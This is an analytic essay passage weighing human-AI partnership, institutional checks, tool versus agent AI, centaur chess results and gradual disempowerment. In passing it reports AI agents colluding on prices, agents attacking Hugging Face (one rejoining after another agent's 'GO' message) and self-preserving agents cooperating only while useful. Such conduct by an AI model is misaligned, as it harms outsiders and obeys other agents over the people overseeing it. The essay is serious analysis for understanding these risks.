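This argument is much stronger when it is about how agents interact than when it is about how many there are. Their number alone is a weak reason, because a company can correct a model once and every copy inherits the correction. As an example of interaction, suppose two shops let agents set their prices. Each agent watches the other, and after some weeks both charge well above the price competition would normally produce. A person who rated the agents' decisions one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them.

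People also could not watch every agent individually. Evans and colleagues expect eight billion people to share the world with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions. If there were 800 billion agents, or 100 per person, and everyone spent an hour a day supervising them, each agent would get 36 seconds of attention a day. With eight trillion agents, each would get less than four seconds.

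Evans and colleagues' answer is institutional alignment. Human societies rely on lasting templates such as courts, markets and bureaucracies, which define roles and attach norms to them, so they do not have to count on every member being virtuous. A courtroom works, they argue, because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. The medical researcher's review could be reorganised in the same way. One model would argue that the kidney drug works, another that it does not, and a third would rule on which claims the papers support. The researcher would hear appeals. The procedure would leave a record of who had claimed what, and it would continue if a developer replaced one of the arguing models with a newer version.

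Evans and colleagues would extend this to government, with checks and balances like those in a constitution. Companies and public bodies already use AI in hiring, sentencing and deciding who gets benefits, which raises the question of who should audit it. Under the proposal, governments would run AI systems with openly stated values, such as transparency, equity and due process, to check the systems of private companies and of other branches of government, and private systems would check the government's in return. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm, and a court's AI might examine whether an executive agency's risk scores meet constitutional standards. Without such systems, they write, the US Securities and Exchange Commission will have to rely on business graduates with spreadsheets to fight collusion among AI-assisted trading platforms.

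The hiring audit could begin by comparing how often the algorithm invites men and women to interview. If it invites 30 of every 100 male applicants and 21 of every 100 women, the women's rate is 70 per cent of the men's. US federal guidelines of 1978 treat anything below 80 per cent as a rough warning sign. The department's AI could then resubmit thousands of the same applications with only the applicant's sex changed, and count how many decisions differ. A human auditor could never do that by hand, which is a strong argument for the proposal. But the audit requires access to the algorithm, so it depends on a law that makes the company provide that access and a department willing to enforce it.

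The courtroom example also gives less support than it seems to, because courts take great care over who fills each role. Governments vet judges and can remove them, lawyers can lose their licences, and a judge will dismiss a juror who knows the defendant. If copies of one model filled all three roles in the researcher's review, the procedure would look the same but the verdict would be worth much less. A labour department that rented its auditing model from the company it was auditing would have a similar problem.

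Evans and colleagues take the principle that power must check power from the American founders, drawing on James Madison's *Federalist* No. 51. Madison relied on officials' motives as well as on the structure of government. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote, and he wanted officials to have personal reasons for defending their own branch. An auditing model has no career to protect, so someone has to train it to have a firm disposition to report what it finds. Evans and colleagues come close to admitting this when they call for government AI systems with openly stated values. Institutional alignment can therefore supplement the training of individual models, and sometimes catch what that training misses, but it cannot replace it.

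According to Neely, the DeepMind Institute essay holds that performance depends little on whether a human, an AI or a mixed group fills a role. He accepts this for the quality of the output but not for accountability. He argues that a regulator cannot inspect a system that keeps rebuilding itself, but can ask who designed the orchestration, what that person allowed it to do and who is accountable when it does something nobody intended. He wants every organisation to name one executive responsible for the whole system, including the parts it bought from others.

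### Bounded services and plural technology

The idea of many AI systems checking one another is older than today's agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to picturing very advanced AI as a mind with goals. He observed that AI development in practice produces a stream of products that perform tasks. He expected these services to multiply until together they could do almost anything, including developing new services. AI would still speed up its own improvement, but openly and across a whole research industry rather than inside one opaque agent that rewrites itself.

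Drexler gives translation as an example of a safe service. A translation system might become better than any human translator, and might need broad knowledge of the world to do so, but its job would still be to translate. On this plan, safety comes from keeping the system's job narrow, even when its knowledge is broad. In the researcher's hospital, one service might find trials, another might recalculate their statistics, and a third might list side effects. None would have the task of curing kidney disease, and a committee of doctors would decide what to do with the results.

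People can control bounded services at several points. Developers can limit the information and computing power that cross each service's boundary. Rival services can compete and look for one another's mistakes, and Drexler argued that any collusion between them would be fragile and easy to disrupt. People could guide and monitor basic research from outside its fastest loop, so they need not slow it down. He did not claim that this solves the problem of controlling AGI, and one of his headings reads "The AI-services model brings ample risks". Cheap and powerful services could help bad actors, make addictive products or enable someone to build a dangerous agent. He also wanted further study of how to keep a collection of services from behaving like an agent.

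Drexler thought that general-purpose agents would offer no compelling value beyond what services could provide. AI companies have since invested heavily in such agents, partly because customers would rather state a goal than assemble services to reach it. His plan has held up better as a design than as a prediction. It would also make failures easier to trace than in the mixed society that Evans and colleagues describe. Under Drexler's plan, developers set the boundaries between services in advance, so an investigator can work out which service failed. This is harder when an agent copies itself and reassigns the work as it goes, because the boundaries change every few minutes.

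Evans and colleagues call their view a "plurality model" and cite the book *Plurality* (2024). The economist Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, wrote it with a community of contributors. Weyl and Tang want technology that helps people cooperate across their differences without erasing those differences. They favour tools such as Polis, which Taiwanese officials and volunteers used in a 2015 public consultation on regulating Uber. Participants write short statements and vote on other people's, but cannot reply, which removes much of the reward for provoking others. The software groups participants by how they vote and displays the statements that win support in every group.

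In Polis, software organizes a conversation among people without taking part in it. Evans and colleagues depart somewhat from this model by predicting that most of the minds in the next intelligence explosion will be non-biological. Agreement across groups is meaningful because each vote represents a person. If AI agents could also vote, anyone with enough computing power could produce whatever consensus they wanted. A society of people and AI agents would need rules about who or what counts as a member, and adopting the name "plurality" does not provide those rules.

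### From reversible partnership to a single organism

Advocates of networks disagree about how closely people and AI should be joined. In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) proposes "conditional mutualism", a relationship in which people and AI develop together under institutions that keep it reciprocal, reversible, psychologically safe and socially legitimate. This would replace the older ideal of the obedient machine, familiar from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Chakraborty argues that obedience works poorly when people's wishes conflict or when they have not fully worked out what they want.

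A standard model from ecology, much simpler than Chakraborty's, shows why conditions are necessary. Let *x* measure how well people do and *y* how well AI does, with 1 as the level that each would reach alone:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x* + *ay*)

d*y*/d*t* = *y*(1 − *y* + *bx*)

Here *a* is the effect of AI on people and *b* the effect of people on AI. As long as *ab* is less than 1, the pair settles at

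*x* = (1 + *a*)/(1 − *ab*) and *y* = (1 + *b*)/(1 − *ab*)

| Effect on people (*a*) | Effect on AI (*b*) | People end at | AI ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Closer coupling brings larger gains, but also a larger loss if the partner disappears. When both effects are 0.9, people drop from 10 to 1 if they lose the AI. If *ab* reaches 1, the model has no resting point. With effects of 0.1 and 0.9, both sides still gain, though AI gets most of the benefit. Changing the sign of one effect turns the partnership into parasitism, which is just as stable as the even exchange in the top row.

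In these terms, reversibility means that people would still reach 1 on their own if the AI were removed. This is only an assumption of the model. If people had lost skills in the meantime and could reach only 0.5, they would be worse off than before they started using the AI.

Chakraborty's model has separate physical, psychological and social layers and a term for governance. Chakraborty proves conditions under which the model settles into one stable state. In simulations, governed mutualism scored high on an index of coexistence, with almost no domination of one side by the other. Too little or too much governance could lead to domination, to a relationship that locked people in for little benefit, or to restricted development. The simulations show that the proposal is coherent, but they are poor evidence about real institutions. Chakraborty built governance into the equations as a stabilising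 force, so the finding that it stabilises the system restates part of the starting assumption.

Other advocates want to make the partnership irreversible because they expect any looser arrangement to break down. They argue that an obedient AI will outgrow its orders, an isolated AI will lose out to rivals with more freedom, and a ruling AI will eventually have no use for people. They think the only stable arrangement is a single organism in which neither people nor AI can function without the other, like a cell and its mitochondria. Some suggest that no AI should be able to move money or fire a weapon until several separate systems, each with its own code and human supervisors, have approved.

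That last suggestion is sensible, but it works only if the supervisors can refuse, which requires them to remain distinct enough from the system to judge it. The argument for merger also relies on reasoning that counts against merger. If competition rewards companies that free their AI from human control, it will also reward a company that finds a way to replace the human half of the organism. People would then still depend on an AI that no longer depended on them.

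### What past mergers can show

Both essays by Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, one of them written with Bratton, rely on what biologists call major evolutionary transitions. Simple cells combined into complex ones, complex cells into animals and plants, and some animals into colonies. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika describe each transition as a symbiosis and see human society as another, so AI would continue a very long pattern.

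We see this pattern partly because successful mergers are the ones that left living descendants. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 close partnerships arise between species, 20 of them end in merger, and 5 of the merged organisms have living descendants. A biologist who listed the merged organisms alive today would find five successes and no failures, even though three-quarters of the mergers failed and only one partnership in 2,000 led to a lasting merger. The same bias affects the real record, because a failed merger between two microbes leaves almost no trace. Countless other lineages were also living alongside those that failed, whereas there is only one human civilisation in which to try symbiosis with AI.

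The mergers that lasted show that the whole survived, but not that its parts did well. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika acknowledge that parts that join lose the ability to survive and reproduce alone, and the absorbed bacterium lost it completely. Their social examples also don't show that the parts benefited. The Sumerian system of grain accounts may have been more intelligent than the scribe who kept them, but that doesn't show whether the scribe was better off, let alone the farmers who handed over the grain.

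Biology also suggests when a symbiosis is likely to stay beneficial, and the idea is not encouraging for AI. A microbe that passes only from parent to offspring does well when its host has many healthy offspring, so evolution tends to make it mild or useful. A microbe that spreads between unrelated hosts can harm them and still prosper. The rule has exceptions, such as the bacterium *Wolbachia*, which passes from mother to offspring in many insects but kills the males in some of them. Mitochondria, however, fit the rule well because they reach the next generation only through the host's eggs.

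An AI model spreads because companies copy and sell it, which they can do whether or not its users thrive, as long as they keep paying. Earlier human institutions joined members of one species, who all needed food and grew old. People and AI systems share much less, so any common interest between them must come from contracts, laws and the choices of AI companies. The evolutionary record makes it plausible that combinations of people and machines will have abilities that neither has alone, but it does not suggest that the people will benefit automatically.

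### AI as stored human culture

The most serious objection comes from people who share much of the network advocates' outlook. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models belong with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered, and that they are not minds or partners. A market price condenses many facts about who wants what into one number, which buyers can act on without knowing those facts. A language model similarly condenses an enormous body of text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

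Such summaries lose information, sometimes with serious results. Central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where the instability that led to the 2008 crisis was building. Farrell and colleagues expect large models to be most accurate about common situations and least accurate about rare or new ones, which may make culture more uniform. They also argue that these technologies need people who can observe a changing world, revise their beliefs and invent new goals, because without them there would be nothing new to store.

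If they are right, symbiosis between people and AI is the wrong description, since a model, like a library, is not an organism and has no interests to balance against its users'. Farrell and colleagues point out that the people who produce information and those who distribute it depend on each other, but their economic interests conflict because each wants the other's work to be cheap. Large models sharpen this conflict because a few companies own them. On this reading, the medical researcher's partners are the company that runs her search model and the scientists whose papers it uses.

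Much of the case for networks survives this objection. Courts and audits can constrain how people use a technology as well as how a mind behaves, so institutional alignment does not require AI to be a partner. Farrell and colleagues themselves suggest building "society-like" ecologies in which models with different perspectives debate one another. James Evans is an author of both papers, which helps to explain the overlap. The objection does weaken the idea that good arrangements will evolve on their own. Print acquired editors, peer review and libel laws, and finance acquired deposit insurance and regulators, only because people worked for them over long periods, often against opposition.

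The comparison with libraries has been harder to defend since 2025, because AI agents have now solved an open problem in mathematics and broken into a company's servers, which no library catalogue ever did. Farrell and his co-author Shalizi responded to this difficulty in The Economist in the autumn of 2026. They compare a model to the singers of oral epics, who rebuilt the story at each performance from stock characters, phrases and scenes instead of memorising thousands of lines. An agent does something similar with nearly everything people have written down, and it can also send commands to ordinary software and work the results into the story. They describe agents as animated storybooks, far more than parrots and much stranger than gods.

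This version allows that AI can act, and so gives up much of the 2025 paper's contrast between AI and agents. It also raises a practical doubt about the courtroom. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, one agent had apparently stopped after recognising what it was part of. Another agent then sent it a message reading "GO", with a six-minute deadline, and it rejoined the attack. Farrell and Shalizi think the message moved it onto a different narrative track. A model given the role of judge may likewise play that role only until some text suggests another, whereas a human judge who received such a message would at least know that she was still the judge.

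## The case that people will add little to advanced AI

Both forms of partnership assume that people improve the result. Sceptics think this will be true only until machines no longer need help. Licklider also expected this period to end, though he would not commit himself on how long it would last. The sceptics expect it to be short, and they often cite chess, where computers went from easy to beat to unbeatable within one champion's career.

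The independent researcher Gwern makes the fullest case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay answers a 2011 proposal by Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky wanted developers to build powerful AI as a tool like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. Karnofsky expected tools to be extremely useful and far safer than agents. Gwern replies that people who use agents will outcompete those who use tools.

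### The cost of waiting for approval

Gwern's economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, the computer engineering rule that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less because the other parts come to take up most of the time. In high-frequency trading, for example, software buys and sells within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, better software can at most double the system's speed.

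Let *h* be the person's share of the original time, and suppose the machine comes to do its own part *s* times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

which can never exceed 1/*h*. Suppose an AI works on a report for 54 minutes and a person takes another 6 to approve it.

| Speed of the AI | AI's own time | Total with approval | Speed-up from dropping approval |
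|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54 min | 60 min | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 5.4 min | 11.4 min | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 32 s | 6 min 32 s | 12 times |
| 1,000 times faster | 3 s | 6 min 3 s | 112 times |

The person does the job equally well in every row, but the cost of keeping her rises from one row to the next. Gwern adds that a company may eventually replace her with an AI that is worse in many ways, as long as it is much faster or cheaper.

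The law applies to a single chain of steps. Ten people can approve ten reports at once, and an AI can start its next report while the previous one awaits approval. People are also not always the slowest step. The medical researcher wants trials that followed patients for at least two years, and an hour of her time is negligible beside that. The argument is strongest where every other step happens inside computers, as in trading and much of software development.

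### Learning by acting

Gwern gives more weight to a second argument, that an AI allowed to act also becomes more intelligent, because it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a drug starts to work at some dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, and each test shows only whether one dose works. An AI needs roughly a thousand results from randomly picked doses to place the threshold within a milligram or so. If it can pick the doses itself, it can try 500 first, then 250 or 750, and halve the range each time, which takes only ten tests because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, narrowing the error to a fraction ε of the range takes about log₂(1/ε) chosen tests, compared with about 1/ε random ones.

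AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, shows the same effect on a larger scale. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it about as strong as a professional. It then played against itself and became stronger than any human player. Human records also have gaps, because experts avoid the worst mistakes. Gwern notes that Go programs trained only on such records can respond badly to strategies so poor that no person would try them.

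Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always give advice instead of acting. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is pointless, and enough time to benefit from its experiments.

The proof compares one AI with another, so it doesn't show that a person adds nothing to either. Many of the actions Gwern describes are also fairly harmless, such as choosing which photographs to train on or how long to work on a hard problem. A developer could allow all of these and still require a person to approve every email. Language models also got most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, without choosing what to read. But developers have since relied heavily on training by trial and reward to make models good at long tasks, as Gwern would have expected.

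Gwern could reply to Karnofsky that keeping a person in charge of each decision does not by itself make a system a mere tool, and Google Maps itself is a good example. Drivers can refuse any suggestion, yet the system as a whole directs cars around a city. Drivers follow its routes, which changes the traffic, and Google uses data about their journeys to adjust the product to increase use and advertising revenue.

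### Competition

The third argument is that a single firm willing to drop human approval puts pressure on all the others, even if most people don't want autonomous AI. In the table's third row, such a firm works 12 times as fast as one that keeps human approval. Gwern thinks customers will reward firms that do this, because they want a task done rather than good advice on how to do it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the same point about AI companies, which build agents because their users want them and it makes business sense.

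Armies face similar pressure. Gwern describes a US drone programme that grew faster than the Air Force could hire and keep pilots, and signs that overseers were starting to approve decisions without scrutiny. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but expects the pressure to remain.

### Why a brain implant would not help much

Elon Musk and Sam Altman hope that people can keep up with AI by connecting their brains to it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued against this in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *SRG 4*, a reading group's guide to the book, lists his reasons: implants carry serious health risks, the senses already bring in information very well, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks. The retina alone sends nearly 10 million bits per second to a large area of the brain that specialises in interpreting them. Sending in more data would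 not make anyone think faster unless the rest of the brain also improved. Engineers who could build that improvement would have built a human-level AI, which would work just as well outside a human body.

Bostrom's figure is for information going into the brain. Output is much slower, and Neuralink's claimed record for controlling a cursor is only about 11 bits per second, so an implant has more room to help with output. But approving a report takes only one bit. If the person in the table spends two of her 360 seconds clicking a button, a perfect implant would save her only those two seconds, because she spends the rest reading and thinking.

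Decoding has improved since Bostrom wrote. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) points to studies in which patterns learned from one person's brain signals carried over to other people. It expresses the hope that a model trained on many people's recordings will cut the time needed to adjust a device to a new user from hours to minutes. These findings slightly weaken Bostrom's separate claim that brains could not pass concepts directly to one another because each stores them in its own way. Better decoding would make implants more practical but would not speed up their users' judgement.

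### The 2005 freestyle tournament

In 1985 Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at the same time and beat them all. In 1997, as world champion, he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes the idea of people and machines playing as partners instead of opponents. Freestyle chess took the idea furthest by letting players use any help they liked, including friends, databases and chess engines (programs that calculate moves).

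Hydra, a chess machine with special hardware and up to 32 processors, failed to reach the quarter-finals of a 2005 freestyle tournament on the website Playchess. When four teams were left, three of them led by grandmasters, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player in the world.

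Four days later the fourth team won. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) revealed that it consisted of two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with three ordinary computers. Cramton's chess rating was 1685 and Stephen's was just under 1400, about 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters they faced. In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who also had computers and a strong human colleague. Some people suspected that Kasparov had secretly helped them, but he denied it.

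The winners explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, either from their own experience or because several engines agreed on them. Each of them then explored different lines, and they compared the best lines across engines, mainly Shredder and Fritz. They knew which kinds of position each engine misjudged, and they could sometimes spot consequences that an engine missed because they lay beyond the depth of its search, a limitation called the horizon effect.

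They also prepared thoroughly. Against Dobrov they chose an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of computer games, and on move 16 they played an idea he had found in a correspondence game. By then they had more time on the clock than at the start, because each move added 15 seconds. Later they played a move that fitted their plan instead of the one that nearly every engine ranked first.

Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* quotes Kasparov's famous lesson from the result: "Weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone". He found it more remarkable that the same combination also beat strong players who had machines but a worse process.

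The tournament does show that people can improve a machine that plays much better than they do, since Cramton and Stephen helped their far stronger engines by choosing what the engines should analyse. But the tournament is weak evidence that process matters more than chess skill. One win decided the four-game final, and the other three games were draws. The amateurs also admitted that they had nearly lost an earlier match. Stephen did not reach the final of the next tournament, and according to ChessBase's *Brilliancy in computer assisted chess*, he let Shredder play his last game in that tournament alone. The ZackS team finished 54th of 112 in the main event of June 2007.

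### Do people still improve a chess engine?

Gwern dates the change to about 2007, when more wins began to come from human mistakes, even slips of the mouse. The sixth PAL tournament, held that summer, partly supports this. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that the engine Rybka, running alone on 32 processors, won the main event without losing a game. Engines playing alone took five of the ten places in the final, and no grandmaster qualified. In the final, however, players knew their opponents and could prepare for them. A team led by Rybka's author won, and the 32-processor machine came sixth (*Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007).

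The most useful figures come from a longer tournament seven years later, in which 30 players each played all the others. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, gave the results after 18 of the 29 rounds. In 96 games against engines playing alone, centaurs won 24, drew 59 and lost 13, for a score of 53.5 to 42.5. They had white, and so the advantage of moving first, in 54 of those games.

In Nickel's totals, the centaurs scored 65 per cent with White and 44 per cent with Black. If they had played each colour equally often, they would have scored about 54 per cent, equivalent to a lead of some 30 rating points. If each game counts as an independent trial, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 49 to 60 per cent, which just includes 50 per cent, or no advantage. Hardware also varied, and against one private engine on very powerful computers the centaurs only broke even, with 4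 wins, 4 losses and 22 draws.

Nickel thought the centaurs' advantage lay mainly in their preparation of openings. They could also compare engines and choose a long-term plan, but they lost time and made mistakes operating the software. In one game a centaur missed a winning move because he trusted engines that judged the position a draw. His opponent had seen the move during the game because a different engine, Komodo, was analysing it. A second program would have helped the centaur who missed the win more than greater chess skill would have.

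The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) reports that a centaur (a combination of person and machine), Anson Williams with a team of helpers, won the tournament 17 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. avturchin's *Gwern about centaurs* (2018) relays Gwern's forecast that no useful combination of this kind would last more than ten years. Centaurs may have lasted longer than that in chess, depending on when the ten years begin and whether their small lead in 2014 was real.

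Later evidence is thin. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* describes a new opening move that a human player thought of. Engines dismissed the move in shallower searches, but a computer confirmed it in a deeper one. This shows that people can still contribute an idea, though an engine with more time might have found the move without help. *Chess as a prediction model of the artificial intelligence* doubts that centaurs are better than machines alone, but concedes that a lack of data makes the claim hard to refute.

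Chess engines are now so strong that new data on what people add to them is hard to collect. AI Factory's *The World Computer Chess Championship 2024* rates the best programs at about 3645, compared with a human record of 2882. By the standard rating formula, the record holder would score about one point in a hundred games against them. Top engines mostly draw with one another, so a person who improved one slightly might never turn a draw into a win. It is reasonable to think that people now add almost nothing to a top engine during a game, but no large recent tournament has tested this.

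### Automating AI research

Gwern expects AI systems designed by other AI systems to outperform those that people design by hand. If so, people may eventually lose the work of AI research too. While people still do part of the research, the time they take limits how much AI can speed up the whole, as Amdahl's law describes. If an AI instantly did the work that had taken a quarter of a laboratory's research time, the research would go only 1.33 times as fast. If it did the work that had taken nine-tenths of the time, the research would go 10 times as fast, and the people doing the rest would account for all of the remaining time.

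A company could measure how much people still contribute to an AI's research by running the same tasks twice, once with staff free to step in and once without them. Controlled studies of human-AI teams make comparisons of this kind. Counting how often staff step in would not be enough, since an intervention may rescue a project or only save an agent a few minutes.

### Goals, rules and other people's losses

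A commenter on avturchin's post objected that results from chess, where options are limited and nothing is hidden, do not carry over easily to other work. Chess also has an agreed goal and a clear winner, whereas a medical researcher has to decide whether a drug that lengthens life but causes constant nausea counts as a success. A model might predict patients' preferences better than the researcher can, but patients still have a right to choose for themselves.

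Sceptics can accept this and reply that setting a goal takes very little time. If the researcher states her aim on Monday and an agent does everything else until Friday, she keeps her authority, but she is delegating the work rather than taking part in it. The reply from chess is therefore strongest when people discover what they want as they work, as she did when she narrowed her question after reading the first summary.

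People can also change the rules of competition. After the 32-processor machine's success in 2007, the freestyle organisers considered making participants enter their moves by hand. They also planned slower games, which many players wanted because these might give people a better chance to contribute. A government can require human approval before a bank refuses a loan. Rival states have no higher authority to set such rules for them, so the argument from competition is harder to answer for weapons than for banking.

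Removing human approval can help a firm compete but harm everyone else. Suppose approval costs a firm $10 million a year by slowing its work. Without it, the firm runs a 1 per cent chance each year of a failure that would cost the firm $200 million and outsiders $2 billion. The firm's expected loss is $2 million a year, so it gains $8 million a year by removing approval. Outsiders lose an expected $20 million, which makes the overall result a loss of $12 million. The sceptics could therefore be right that competition will lead firms to remove human approval, but doing so could still be a mistake.

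This calculation assumes that she would catch the failure. Gwern doubts that people in her position can, because those who mostly watch a machine lose their skill and may introduce more errors than they correct. Such an overseer would still cost the firm $10 million a year without making outsiders any safer.

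## The case for keeping people and AI separable

Defenders of separability expect much the same competition that the sceptics describe, and see it as a reason to keep some distance from AI. They think deep integration is itself a hazard, because it can weaken people's ability to judge AI, stop it and work without it, even when every system works as intended.

### How a state could stop needing its citizens

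In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they fail if they neglect people too badly. Each role that passes from people to AI weakens this dependence a little. Kulveit and colleagues think the dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

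Suppose a democracy hands work to AI one department at a time. At first the government gets most of its revenue from taxing people's work, so it has a financial reason to educate them. If it spends $1 billion on schools, which raises later wages by $4 billion in today's money, and it taxes wages at 30 per cent, it gets back $1.2 billion. Companies then start using AI for most skilled work, and the same schooling raises wages by only $1 billion. Parents want the schools as much as before, but the government now gets back only $300 million and loses $700 million. It can tax the profits of AI companies instead.

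Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which relies on income such as oil revenue. Citizens who pay little tax tend to participate less in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal.

Next, the civil service adopts software that can process benefit claims all night, apply the rules consistently and never take a bribe. But a human official might find a way round a cruel rule, and the software won't. Then AI takes over much of the work of the police and the army. Human officers and soldiers come from the population that the government rules, so a government that treats people badly enough risks disobedience or a coup. Surveillance systems and autonomous weapons remove much of that risk and help the government stop protests before they grow. Eventually AI systems draft and interpret the laws, which become so complicated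 that citizens need AI to find out what their rights are.

The country holds elections throughout. Crime may fall and services may improve, and no minister has to intend any harm. But a government that once needed its citizens to pay, serve and obey now needs little from them except votes, and it is better able to influence how they vote. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, since people may still live well. Under absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to secure food, shelter or basic freedoms.

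Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would move the problem elsewhere, because people would then depend for money on a government they no longer had economic influence over.

Oil wealth does not always weaken democracy. Norway was already a democracy when companies found oil off its coast in 1969, and it has remained one. Pensioners in many countries do little paid work but have great influence because they vote. Some groups can therefore keep deliberate control after they stop being economically useful. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still needs workers, soldiers and officials, and that pensioners benefit from institutions built around people the state needs. Nobody has tested democracy in a country that hardly needed its people's work.

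*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. This assumption matters because if AI stopped improving once it could do a third of the work in the imagined democracy, the government would still need the people who did the rest. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues requires AI to become a better substitute for people in almost every role, though not through a sudden leap.

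### What the absorbed partner loses

Kulveit and colleagues treat people's usefulness as their protection. Judging by mitochondria, usefulness protects a partner's survival better than it protects the partner's independence. Almost every cell in the human body depends on its mitochondria, yet each human mitochondrion carries only 37 genes, 13 of which code for proteins. Mitochondria need more than a thousand kinds of protein to work, and the genes for nearly all of these are now in the cell's nucleus.

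Natural selection can produce such a loss through steps that each benefit the whole. Suppose the absorbed bacterium has a gene for making a nutrient that its host already supplies. The gene costs energy to maintain and brings no benefit, so cells whose bacteria lack it leave 1 per cent more descendants in each generation. If one cell in 10,000 starts without the gene, the ratio of cells without it to cells with it after 1,000 generations is

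(1 / 9,999) × 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2.1

so about two cells in three now lack the gene. No cell has suffered from the loss, but those bacteria can no longer live anywhere that does not supply the nutrient. After a complete merger, as *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* explains, the parts can reproduce only within the whole, and natural selection acts on the whole and no longer on each part separately.

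In their 2025 opinion article *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue that people and AI could come to function as one evolutionary individual as they grow more dependent on each other (introduction reprinted in Bownds, 2025). They point to early signs of this in AI's influence on people's choice of partners and careers, and in people's reliance on AI for memory and decisions. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes a possible division of labour in which AI serves as the information centre while people provide energy and reproduction.

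They do not conclude that people should prevent such a merger at all costs. Hochberg says it would be neither anomalous "nor necessarily threatening", because the parts also lost some autonomy in earlier mergers, which led to more complex and stable forms of life. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that the two biologists find it hard to predict whether a merger would be adaptive. They want people to steer the change towards cooperation while keeping human agency.

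Those two aims may conflict. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, writes that the parts have lost autonomy in every known transition of this kind, and that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the lineage that started the transition will be in control. People made AI but could end up like mitochondria, essential and subordinate.

Natural selection could act fully on combinations of people and AI only if the combinations reproduced. Today's AI systems persist and change through updates, without producing independent offspring. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, imagined getting round this by giving each child a device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices, so that families inherited their AI along with their genes. An AI that spread only in this way would do better when its users had more children,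 just as microbes that pass only from parent to child do better when their hosts reproduce, which usually keeps them mild. But the AI could help people have children while still leaving them unable to live without it.

A thousand human generations take about 25,000 years, so this danger is not urgent, but companies could change much faster. Rainey suggests that a business might store its routines, knowledge and training methods in AI systems and copy them into new organisations, which would select staff who complied with them. If businesses that left little to human judgement produced the most successful copies, market competition could spread this arrangement within years.

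*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* points out that people can become unable to live apart from their society without that society becoming an organism that reproduces. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) adds that selection does not by itself make AI selfish or dangerous, since much depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. A developer who decides which models to copy is like a dog breeder. These replies weaken the prediction of a new organism more than they weaken the case for separability, because people could lose the ability to manage without AI even if developers chose carefully which models to copy, and whether or not anything new evolved.

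### An AI without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues doubt that people could sustain a partnership with highly capable agents. An agent that seeks to preserve itself has a reason to cooperate while it needs people, but perhaps not afterwards. Bengio and colleagues think AI is more like an invasive species than a predator that would starve without its prey, because companies design AI to do what people already do. They propose instead Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict events without trying to cause them.

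Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as a matter of degree, depending on how many actions are open to a system, how strongly it pursues goals and how intelligent it is. The plan they describe is to restrict the system's actions and goals while making it as intelligent as possible.

Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model would generate theories that might explain the available data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If *D* is the data, *T* a theory and *a* an action that some other AI agent proposes, the chance that the action does harm is

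*P*(harm | *a*, *D*) = Σ *P*(*T* | *D*) × *P*(harm | *a*, *T*)

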